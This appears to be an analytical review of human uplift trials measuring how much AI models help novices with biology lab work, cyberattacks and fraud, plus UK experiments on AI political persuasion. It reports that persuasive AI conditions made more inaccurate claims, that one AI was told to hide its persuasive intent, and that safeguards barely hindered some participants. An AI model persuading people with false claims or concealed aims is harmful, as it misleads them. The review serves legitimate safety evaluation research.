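When AISI published the result, it did not say how many people took part, how it recruited them, whether it assigned them to groups at random, how long they had, which models they used or whether the safeguards were switched on. None of the posts listed in the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* up to late October 2026 appears to give these details. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the groups were comparable at the start, whether a member of the public could get the same help from the same models, or whether AISI chose this outcome in advance rather than picking it from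 several.

The accuracy of the grading is also uncertain. When AISI tested its automatic graders on a different task, human experts marked down more than 70% of a small sample of AI-written protocols that the graders had rated feasible. If AISI used similar graders in the study with people, they may have scored long, confident text too highly, and the AI group probably produced more of that text. AISI checked some AI-written protocols in a laboratory, which makes the rubric more credible, but it has not said how many.

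AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. This is a good reason, but it hardly applies to the number of participants or how they were assigned. AISI has said it hopes to release more results from its behavioural research on laboratory work.

AISI has said even less about its laboratory experiments. In the internal studies where novices completed hard tasks with a language model, those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. AISI did not report how often a comparison group succeeded, so readers cannot calculate uplift. The link is also hard to interpret because persistent people may both ask more questions and do better without help.

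### The Los Alamos pilot

Los Alamos National Laboratory began assessing in July 2024 how GPT-4o could help people with standard biological experiments, Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues reported in *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (2024). OpenAI provided the models and explained how they worked, while Los Alamos designed the experiments, according to the laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025). The laboratory funded the study through its internal research programme, and its own ethics board for research on people approved it.

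Romero-Severson and colleagues recruited ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory and randomly split them into two groups of five. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use ChatGPT o1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. Participants tried to get harmless bacteria to produce a precursor of insulin, a task that takes about three days and uses common techniques. Each person worked separately while staff watched, and those who failed could try once more.

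| Outcome | ChatGPT and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Test confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The AI group did better on every measure, but by only one or two people. If ChatGPT had made no difference, randomly dividing the same ten people would still have given its group at least three of the four first-attempt successes about 26% of the time. The trial was too small to meet the strictest standards of statistical significance. Even if all five ChatGPT users had succeeded and the other five people had failed, a standard exact test would have given a p-value of about 0.008.

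The procedure probably reduced the difference further, because an expert briefly helped participants in either group when they were stuck so that they could continue. Romero-Severson and colleagues also concluded that the task had been too easy to separate the groups well, since most participants without AI eventually completed it. They describe the results as consistent with uplift, but the results are also consistent with no uplift.

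They go on to argue that trials of this kind should not aim mainly at statistical significance, because people vary widely in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is hard to measure. They also think regulators and developers do not currently need a single yes-or-no answer. They would rather have a detailed record of what happens at each stage, including the number and type of mistakes, and would give equal weight to the numbers and to observations of how people use the AI.

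Their strongest example comes from the preparations for the trial. Most volunteers who tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak found it distracting, although the team had expected beginners to prefer it to text. This version also repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The final version seemed to avoid this, though some participants complained that its long answers slowed them down. From such observations, the researchers identified a possible safeguard that a comparison of success rates would not have suggested: a model could refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

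Description is much weaker than a comparison of people with and without AI at showing whether AI made the difference. Researchers usually deal with variation between people by testing more of them, so variation does not make a comparison pointless. Some people probably do need a yes-or-no answer. OpenAI had wanted its 2024 study to lead to a "tripwire", a result that would signal the need for caution, and that requires a clear answer on whether the tripwire has been crossed.

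The Los Alamos researchers still see a use for large trials. As a rough rule, they suggest at least 100 people in the AI group when the imagined attacker has only a 1% chance of giving up after a failure, which would make the trial at least twenty times the size of theirs. Such trials are too slow to repeat for every new model, so they propose running one or more, perhaps through a consortium, to observe where AI helps, and then turning those points into automatic tests. The sample would be large enough to show which observations matter.

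### Cybersecurity and crime

In its early months, AISI worked with the consultancy Trail of Bits to assess how much language models could help a novice carry out a cyberattack. According to Verdict, AISI found that the models could help with some malicious tasks. AISI later commissioned RAND to run the main government-funded trial, which tested 157 people on three chains of tasks.

That trial mostly found no significant uplift, but novices may have benefited more than other participants. On the easiest chain, Aguirre and colleagues estimated that AI raised the share of novices who finished by 18 percentage points, compared with 5 points for people with technical skills. The novices gained most on the opening questions, which suggests that AI helped them get started or motivated them to continue. Among novices who completed a challenge, those with AI were 2.2 times as fast, but this difference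 was not significant either, and the comparison leaves out everyone who gave up.

The harder chains were too difficult to show a difference, the opposite of the problem with the Los Alamos task. Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. It solved each one in under an hour, while the participants had been given up to eight hours. The whole set cost less than $20, and the researchers used simple instructions that required almost no knowledge of cybersecurity. The trial is therefore still useful evidence about people using the chatbots of 2025, but not about what a novice can do now.

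The AI Security Institute (AISI) has apparently published no uplift trial on other crime. Its nearest study, *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), covers romance scams, impersonation of a chief executive and identity theft. The researchers simulated requests from three kinds of criminal, including one with no technical skills, and graded the answers with rubrics they developed with law enforcement experts. They ran more than 20,000 tests on 14 models, according to AISI's *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*. About 88% of the answers scored low on whether a criminal could use them directly.

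One score measured whether a model gathered information better than a basic web search would. The researchers wrote that comparison into the rubric instead of having a group of people search the web. This let them test many models quickly, but the result cannot show whether a real fraudster would have known what to ask or what to do with the answer.

### Who designed the studies

Biologists had the most influence over what the biology studies measured. At RAND, biology and security experts scored the quality of each plan, although Mouton and colleagues presented their method as social science and combined the scores with interviews and chat records. In OpenAI's study, biosecurity specialists from Gryphon wrote the tasks, trained the participants and graded the answers. Rocco Casagrande and Shawn Jackson, who co-wrote that study, later helped AISI with its automatically graded tasks and rubrics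 as consultants at Deloitte. A small group of specialists has therefore shaped how both OpenAI and AISI define a feasible protocol.

The Los Alamos researchers came from departments of theoretical biology and biochemistry and from two national security offices, and none listed a behavioural science department as an affiliation. They were surprised by how much they learned from watching people work, and they called for several independent observers and clear rules about when to step in. Psychologists and anthropologists have long experience with both, and might have warned them that helping people who were stuck would make the comparison less clear.

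AISI's chemistry and biology group has had its own team for research on people, which makes the institute the clearest case of behavioural scientists working on laboratory trials. But AISI credits its trends report to dozens of contributors across all its research areas and does not identify who designed the laboratory studies.

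## The 153-person laboratory trial and the limits of its method

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices in a laboratory. The trial took place between June and August 2025 and had 153 participants, about fifteen times as many as the Los Alamos pilot. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reported that participants with AI did no better on the main measure than those with only the internet.

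### Design, approval and funding

Active Site advertised for participants around Boston, at universities, on social media and at community events. Applicants could have no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Of those who joined, 81% were undergraduates and half had a background in biological subjects, so they were new to laboratory work but not necessarily to biology. They were probably also brighter than average, since the 127 who took a reasoning test at the end averaged about 115 on a scale where the population average is 100.

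Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out which methods and materials to use. The materials were low-risk, and the tasks did not form a single working procedure.

The 76 people in the internet group could use search engines, videos, textbooks and forums, but could not post questions. The 77 in the AI group could also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in.

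An independent statistician assigned people to groups using random numbers published by NIST, the American standards institute. The team had registered in advance which numbers it would use, so nobody could repeat the draw to get groups they preferred. Participants knew whether they had AI, but the staff who judged their work did not. Two couriers collected the samples under coded identities and mixed the two groups' samples before handing them over.

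Active Site preregistered the main outcome before the trial, and filed a detailed analysis plan before the analysts learned who was in which group. The team later replaced its planned statistical test because so few people had succeeded, and it lowered the standard for success in one task after the trial had ended. It made both changes while still blind to the groups, so it could not have chosen them to favour one side. Advarra, an ethics board for research on people, approved the protocol and every amendment, and a biosafety committee also gave its approval.

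The trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, according to Luca Righetti, one of its two senior authors. Righetti works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The money came from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, from Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological risks, and from the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Hong and colleagues credit the Forum itself, not the AI Safety Fund that it manages.

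The funders could comment on the design but had no authority over it. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board, though, and the board had to authorise publication. The Forum, an association of AI developers, therefore had a say in whether a study of its members' products was published. Staff at several of those companies also helped with the design and operations, and a finding of little uplift suits the companies. Blinding and preregistration protect fairly well against a slanted result, but less well against a slanted choice of question.

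### Four successes against five

The main outcome was success at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%). The statistical test could detect only an improvement with AI, not a decline, and gave a p-value of 0.759.

| Outcome | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) | p-value |
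|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.759 |
| Growing human cells | 53 | 42 | 0.059 |
| Assembling DNA | 12 | 14 | 0.752 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 14 | 9 | 0.192 |
| Warm-up: measuring small volumes | 63 | 59 | 0.329 |
| Extension: measuring RNA | 8 | 5 | 0.290 |

So few people succeeded that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead. The nine who succeeded were probably unusually able. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing a virus, about two people in each group would have done both, but at least four did in the AI group and at least five in the other. The main outcome therefore depended heavily on which group a few capable people happened to be in.

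Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, far more than did. With 75 people per group, the trial would have had a 90% chance of detecting that difference. Given how few people in the internet group finished, the AI group would have needed a true success rate of about 22%, or 17 people, for an 80% chance of a significant result. They estimate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had about a 36% chance of detecting it. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would have required at least 250 people per group.

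The result rules out a very large effect in absolute terms. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. Subject experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, had forecast success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. That 15-point gain is very hard to reconcile with four successes among the 77 people who had AI. The trial is less informative about the relative effect, since the interval still includes the possibility that AI users were 2.6 times as likely to finish. The forecasters overestimated how much the models of mid-2025 would help, but those models could still have doubled a novice's chances.

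Most secondary results tended to favour the AI group. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of AI users succeeded at this task, compared with 63% of the others, a significant difference (p = 0.025). This result is suggestive at best, because the team tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests.

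Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps and found that the AI group had a higher completion rate at 21 of them. These leads are not independent evidence, because anyone who completes a late step has usually completed the earlier ones, so the same few people can produce a lead at several steps. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose this model after seeing how few people had finished. Modest help seems more likely than none, and the detail by step supports the Los Alamos researchers' case for recording each stage as well as the final result.

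In the chat records, models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which may explain why AI did not help more. AI users placed their first orders for the DNA task sooner than the internet group, but were no quicker to order the right things. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model. Over the eight weeks, AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped.

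### Why novices did better on a computer

Eight days after the date on Active Site's paper, a study came out with almost the opposite result. It was a collaboration between Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, and SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), 57 novices attempted eight sets of biology tasks on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had no scientific background and answered written questions, using AI on some and only the internet on others. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program, and most of them did one long coding or design task, either with or without AI.

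Novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of a correct answer (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Zhang and colleagues describe them as 4.16 times more accurate, but the figure is an odds ratio, like UK AISI's 4.7. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, a little more than threefold. On three of the four tests with expert results, novices with AI also beat experts who had only the internet. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, which may have been less than the novices had.

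Both results can be right because the tasks require different skills. On a written test, a model can supply the answer and the participant only has to pass it on. Models alone often did better than the novices who used them. On one molecular biology test, models scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. Laboratory work also involves keeping samples sterile, judging whether cells look healthy and noticing one's own mistakes. People learn much of this by watching others. To finish the core tasks, participants had to get all of it right three times.

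Time may also matter. AI brought no gain on only one set of tasks, a virology design problem for which everyone received the key scientific paper at the start. People without AI scored 58% and people with it scored 53%. If much of AI's advantage lies in finding information quickly, that advantage should shrink when people already have the information or have eight weeks to look for it. This explanation is tentative because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions for that problem and some models refused to help with it.

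The participants also differed. Most of those who did Scale's written tasks were hourly-paid staff, and some participants had experience testing models and writing prompts. They may have got more out of a model than Boston undergraduates with four hours of training.

Other studies fit the same division between written and laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) lists two experiments by Anthropic. In one, a controlled trial, Claude Opus 4 raised scores by a factor of 2.53. The other, a laboratory experiment with eight people, found no evidence of uplift. Eight people are far too few to settle anything, and UK AISI's internal laboratory studies may not fit the pattern.

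The laboratory result probably deserves more weight in judging risk. Many of the researchers the *STREAM* team interviewed in 2025 thought tasks on paper were a poor substitute for a real attack. But the computer study is a better measure of the models' knowledge, which could matter more as people get better at using it.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that safeguards barely hindered their participants, citing the 89.6% of AI users who gave no sign of difficulty getting past them. A lack of complaints is weaker evidence than a test in which people try to obtain specific information that a model should refuse to provide.

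### Objections to the method

The trial's models are now well over a year old. Four new leading models came out while it was running, and two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were made available to the AI group partway through. In their interview study, Paskov and colleagues note that such an update does not necessarily invalidate the comparison if all AI users receive it at once. But the result then describes a changing mixture of models. One of their interviewees had a worse problem when the model in a planned cybersecurity study began refusing requests it had previously accepted, and the older version was no longer available.

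Righetti accepts that companies cannot run a trial for every release, since they often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and deploying it. He proposes a large trial about every six months, to check whether the cheaper tests used at each release still predict what people can do. This schedule works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after a release, so it offers little protection once anyone can download a model.

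He thinks the scarcest resource is people who can run such a trial, and that money is not the main obstacle. He puts the cost of two well-known biology benchmarks at $0.4 million and $2.9 million, so the trial was not unusually expensive, but it needed four people's full attention for more than a year. If he is right, occasional grants for single trials will not be enough, because the team may break up before the next one.

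Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a cheaper way to keep up with new models. They would use past trials to work out how benchmark scores relate to uplift, estimate each new model's uplift from its scores, and save human trials for spot checks and worrying cases. There are currently too few comparable laboratory trials to work out that relationship, and the gap between benchmarks and laboratory results is a reason to doubt that it is simple.

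It is also unclear whether novices are the right people to study. Someone with a few years of training knows what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so they may benefit from a model well before a beginner does. Some past attackers had such training, including members of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. If trained people benefit first, a trial with novices would detect the risk late. But novices far outnumber biologists, so even a small increase in their abilities could add many potential attackers.

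Righetti wants researchers to start testing designs for expert trials now, although he expects these trials to be much harder. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success is difficult to define when the task is original research. Experts also vary far more than beginners. Having each person work both with and without AI, as Scale's ten writers did, would help with this variation, as long as researchers vary the order and match the tasks for difficulty.

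Participants assigned to work without AI may use it anyway. One interviewee contrasted this with drug trials, where the control group usually cannot get the drug. Active Site blocked AI on its devices and network, and kept the groups in separate rooms. In an exit survey, 65 of the 76 people in the internet group said they had never used AI during the study, four admitted using it and seven gave no answer. Excluding the four did not change the conclusions. Some others may have lied, but only widespread and effective cheating could have hidden the 15-point gain that forecasters had expected. Paskov and colleagues report another remedy, an "amnesty" after the study in which participants can admit to cheating without penalty.

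Real attackers may be more determined than students on hourly pay. Active Site paid a bonus for completing the protocol, but 25 of its 153 participants dropped out or missed too many sessions. Larger rewards for success might bring participants' motivation closer to an attacker's, but would also make cheating more tempting. Weak motivation could bias the result in either direction, because a determined person might get much more out of a model or might have succeeded with the internet alone.

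Skill with AI is a more serious concern, because it affects only the group that used AI. Two in five AI users never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what has gone wrong in an experiment. People who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, so more use alone may not help. An interviewee from an AI company expected a complete beginner to show little uplift at first and possibly much more after six months of learning to use AI. The trial measured what novices could do with AI in the summer of 2025, but a company deciding whether to release a model also needs to know what they will be able to do a year later.

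Participants' expectations can also affect the result, because there is no placebo for a chatbot and participants know whether they have access to one. People in the internet group became increasingly sure that AI would have helped them, and may have tried less hard as a result. That would have made AI look more useful than it was, so it cannot explain the lack of a difference between the groups.

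Active Site also tested only part of one route to a weapon. It provided the laboratory and left out obtaining materials. Another interviewee pointed out that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on others.

### Guidelines, and what they take from behavioural science

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the 2025 reporting standard, has formal requirements only for benchmarks. In an appendix, it provisionally advises researchers running uplift trials to disclose how they chose the task and recruited participants, what AI training they gave, which safeguards were active and what they did about cheating. For more detailed rules, it refers them to clinical trial standards and to registries used by economists and psychologists.

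*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* is much more detailed, with 33 guidelines. It groups the ways a trial can go wrong under four kinds of validity, taken from Shadish, Cook and Campbell's 2002 textbook on experiments. Active Site's trial does better on some of these than on others.

| Kind of validity | Question | Active Site's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | Do the tasks capture the ability that matters? | Real laboratory work, but only part of the route to a virus |
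| Internal | Did AI cause the difference? | Random assignment and blind assessment, with a little known AI use in the internet group |
| External | Does the result apply to other people, models and places? | Mostly undergraduates near Boston, with models from mid-2025 |
| Statistical conclusion | Are the numbers strong enough for the claim? | Only nine successes on the main outcome |

A fifth principle, transparency, comes from the open-science movement. Active Site did well on this by publishing its analysis plan and code. In other respects, the trial falls short of the guidelines. It used the conventional significance threshold of 0.05 instead of 0.005, and it balanced the groups only by morning or afternoon session, whereas the guidelines recommend balancing them by skill with AI and knowledge of the subject. Nobody has yet shown that following the guidelines improves a study.

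Vaccaro and colleagues disagree with the strict threshold. Like OpenAI before them, they worry more about missing a danger than about raising a false alarm, which reverses the usual priorities of behavioural science. They would keep the threshold at 0.05 and make trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. Either approach would require roughly 500 people per group to detect a doubling from 6.6%. However, a p-value of 0.03 would count as a warning under their approach and as merely suggestive under the stricter one. A stricter threshold makes sense for a scientific claim that others will build on, and a looser one for deciding whether to add a safeguard.

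Their main measure is a ratio:

uplift = performance with AI / performance without AI

In Active Site's main result, novices with AI were 0.79 times as likely to finish as those without it, and the interval around that estimate ends at 2.6. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold increase as an example of an effect worth worrying about, and ask researchers who find no difference to show that the true effect is below such a limit. The trial could support the claim that AI did not make novices five times as likely to finish, but it could not rule out a doubling of their chances. Whether the result is reassuring depends on how large an increase would be dangerous.

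The ratio is also unreliable in small trials. It becomes infinite if nobody succeeds without AI, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as grounds for the highest level of scrutiny. But with groups of five, as at Los Alamos, and a true success rate of 6.6% without AI, about seven in ten trials would have no successes in the group without AI.

These guidelines draw on behavioural science for more than random assignment. The four kinds of validity and the checks on effort and expectations also have a long history in the social sciences. Vaccaro and colleagues also draw on research into how people work with computers. They recommend testing the AI alone, people alone, and people with the AI, to find out whether people using the AI contributed anything or only passed on its answers.

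Most of this, however, is about making comparisons trustworthy, and much less of it draws on theories of how novices learn or when people trust advice. Active Site gave its participants standard psychological questionnaires on self-confidence, perfectionism and attitudes to AI, but Hong and colleagues report the answers only as evidence that the groups were alike at the start. They did test whether reasoning ability or earlier experience changed the effect of AI, and found no clear sign of it. Zhang and colleagues went further and catalogued 28 behaviours. They used language models to classify most of what participants wrote, and report that novices who deferred more to the model tended to do better.

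On this evidence, uplift researchers have borrowed the methods of behavioural science more than its theories. That approach may be enough for a yes-or-no answer about risk, but it does not explain why people get so much less from a model than it can provide, a gap that also appeared in the British medical trial.

The small number of people involved may be one reason. Hong and one other researcher co-wrote both the laboratory trial paper and the interview study, Righetti co-wrote *STREAM*, and two SecureBio researchers worked on both *STREAM* and the Scale study. One interviewee said the uplift world is "still kind of small".

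## The British experiments on political persuasion by AI

UK AISI's largest published experiments on people are influence experiments about political persuasion. They are much easier to run than laboratory trials because they take place entirely on a website. In one, researchers collected data from 8,000 people in six days.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) wrote in *How do AI models persuade?* that there was little evidence of anyone using AI for malicious persuasion at scale, but that this might change. It wanted to find out what makes a model persuasive so that safeguards would address real risks instead of assumed ones.

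### Measuring a change of opinion

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 and published the results in Science in December 2025 as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They recruited British adults through Prolific and had 19 language models argue for 707 political positions on subjects such as immigration, taxation and healthcare.

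Participants first answered three questions about an issue on a scale from 0 to 100 and explained their view in writing. They were then randomly assigned either to a conversation with a model that tried to persuade them of a set position or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Conversations could last from two to ten rounds of messages, and averaged seven rounds and nine minutes. Afterwards, everyone answered the three questions again.

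persuasive effect = average final agreement after persuasion − average final agreement in the control group

If the first group ended at 60 and the control group at 51, for example, the effect would be 9 percentage points. Researchers need the control group because people may answer differently the second time even if nobody has argued with them. The first set of answers lets researchers adjust for where each person started, which makes the estimate more precise.

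The study's total of 76,977 participants counts people once for each experiment they joined. Prolific's records show 42,357 individuals. This repeat counting may explain why Gausen's total for the whole team was higher than AISI's later one.

Talking with a model changed people's opinions considerably more than reading a message it had written. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more. With GPT-4.5, a message moved opinions by 6.9 points and a conversation added 3.6. Experiments that only show people AI-written text therefore probably underestimate how persuasive a chatbot can be.

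### What made a model more persuasive

| Change | Effect in percentage points | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | +1.6 | The trend across 17 models |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 | +3.5 | GPT-4o of August 2024 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, open models | +2.3 | The same models without it (7.3) |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness, commercial models | +0.6 | The same models without it (9.8) |
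| Training on successful conversations, open models | +0.3, not significant | The same models without it |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | Instruction to be as persuasive as possible (8.3) |
| Information about the participant | +0.4 | No such information (8.5) |

Larger models were more persuasive when the researchers gave them all the same further training. Among commercial models, which each company adapts in undisclosed ways, size did not reliably predict persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), although both are thought to be considerably larger.

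The two versions of GPT-4o are probably the same size, so the 3.5-point gap between them presumably comes from OpenAI's later training. The researchers note that this is more than the 3.2 points they would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. The comparison is rough, because it extends a trend far beyond the data and relies on outside estimates of how much computing power the companies used. Still, it suggests governments could miss a jump in persuasiveness if they watched only the size of new models.

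Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to train models to persuade. They first trained models further on about 9,000 of the most successful conversations, which made no significant difference. Their second method used a reward model, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how persuasive a reply would be. At each turn, the chatbot produced at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect.

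According to the July 2025 version of the paper, the reward model raised the persuasive effect of a small version of Llama, an open model that can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. This made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A security institute would probably find this result the most interesting, since people who run an open model themselves can avoid a company's safeguards.

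In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, Hackenburg said that very small models "can be fine-tuned" to be as persuasive as huge commercial ones, which slightly overstates the result. Fine-tuning the small model did little, and the gain came from having a reward model, a version of GPT-4o, choose its replies. A hostile group would need a similar reward model and, to train it, thousands of conversations with measured changes in opinion.

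The researchers also randomly assigned each model one of eight sets of instructions. Asking for facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points. Two techniques from political psychology did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could: moral reframing, which ties an argument to the listener's values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the listener's views at length. Human canvassers have had lasting success with deep canvassing, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that it may be weak only when an AI does it, perhaps because people find AI less empathetic.

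Personalising the models' arguments made them only slightly more persuasive. Since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, people have feared that campaigns could use personal data to find the perfect argument for each voter. The researchers gave models participants' existing opinions and, in some experiments, details such as age, education and party. No method of personalisation increased persuasion by more than one point. Survey answers are much less detailed than the records a large platform holds on its users, so richer data might help more. The researchers note that a small effect can matter when it reaches many people.

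To estimate what a determined campaign might achieve, the team used a statistical model to predict which 500 conversations would be most persuasive, based on the AI model, instructions and training. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation. Among people who initially disagreed, the effect was 26.1 points.

### More facts, more errors

The models that persuaded best made the most factual claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract 466,769 claims from the conversations, and a version of GPT-4o with web search to rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50, and 81% did.

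Many of the conditions that raised persuasion also lowered accuracy. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. GPT-4.5's accuracy fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o's accuracy was also about 12.5 percentage points lower than the older version's. The reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by only 2.2 points. In the 500 conversations chosen for maximum persuasion, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

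Falsehoods do not seem to explain why the models persuaded people. When the researchers told one large model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. AISI suggests that a model may run out of reliable facts as it tries to produce more of them.

The accuracy figures depend on an AI grader. Two professional fact-checkers rated 198 messages, and their average scores correlated closely with the grader's (0.84). But all 198 came from the older GPT-4o, and accuracy fell most in the newer GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The grader relies on web searches, so it may also mark down true claims that are hard to find online, and a model that includes many facts probably makes more such claims.

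On average, each extra claim was associated with 0.3 points more persuasion. This doesn't prove that the claims caused the increase, because conversations with more claims may differ in other ways, such as length. A later paper by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), tested more directly whether making more claims increases persuasion. It compared AI with human persuaders, including 56 elite debaters who had prepared for hours and could earn cash bonuses. AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

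The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. It then did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The limits changed the length and pace of messages as well as the number of claims, so their effects cannot be separated, but the result makes it unlikely that the AI won through some special rhetorical skill.

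Participants in this experiment were also poor at spotting errors. Their sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of inaccurate claims, so voters may not punish a campaign's chatbot for getting its facts wrong.

### Paid listeners and fading effects

Most objections to these results concern how well they carry over to ordinary life. People on Prolific are not a representative sample of the British population. Hackenburg and colleagues answer that weighting their data to match the census for age, sex and education barely changed the results. They also cite earlier research in which effects among paid online participants correlated strongly with effects in representative samples. They are more confident about which techniques work best than about the exact size of each effect.

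A more serious problem is that people might never start a political conversation with an AI unless they are paid to. Participants in the Science study could leave after two rounds and still be paid, and the authors take the average of seven rounds as a sign of real interest. But staying in a conversation they were paid to start doesn't show that they would have started one on their own. The authors accept this and call it perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion in practice. AISI gives the same caveat in its own account.

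Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. This should not last for months, so follow-up surveys are a useful check. One month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained.

The study that compared AI with human persuaders followed up later. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted participants again, and 2,782 people re-rated their opinions on political issues. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer detectable. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up.

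Some change of opinion therefore seems real, but most of it fades. According to the commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, this research and a similar American study suggest that AI persuasion operates "on a different scale" from the modest shifts that can matter in close elections. That description fits the results from the day of the conversation much better than those from ten months later. A campaign that reached people just before a vote could still benefit from a short-lived effect.

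A persuasive chatbot would also have to reach voters. In the 2026 paper, Hackenburg and colleagues argue that exposure can matter more than persuasiveness in mass politics, because the number of people who see a message varies much more than its effect on each of them. Real voters also hear from the other side. The *Science* study compared persuasion with no persuasion, so it cannot show what happens when opposing campaigns both use AI, or when a chatbot replaces a canvasser who would also have been fairly persuasive.

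### Whether changed attitudes lead to action

Governments worry about persuasion mainly because it may change what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether persuasion by AI has this effect, in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. An AI tried to get each participant to sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition or the treatment of pigs. The researchers told the AI not to reveal that it was trying to persuade. The control group talked to an AI about a neutral subject such as recycling.

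To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted only people who finished the process. AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

The effects on money were smaller. In the first experiment, participants could donate part of a bonus of 50 pence to £4, and those who had talked to the persuasive AI gave the organisation 8 pence more on average. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave the money they had raised with that organisation instead of moving it to another charity. In another test, people could click repeatedly to earn money for the cause. The AI slightly increased clicking, but this result depended heavily on one petition about child poverty.

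Across versions of the AI, larger changes in attitudes did not predict more action. In the first experiment, which compared 15 combinations of model and instructions, the combinations that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that produced the most signatures (correlation 0.05). The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies and found a correlation of 0.18. Neither correlation was significant.

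The comparison was between groups, so individuals who changed their minds may still have been more likely to sign. It could also easily have missed a moderate link between attitudes and action. With eight strategies, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and the strategies had fairly similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 points.

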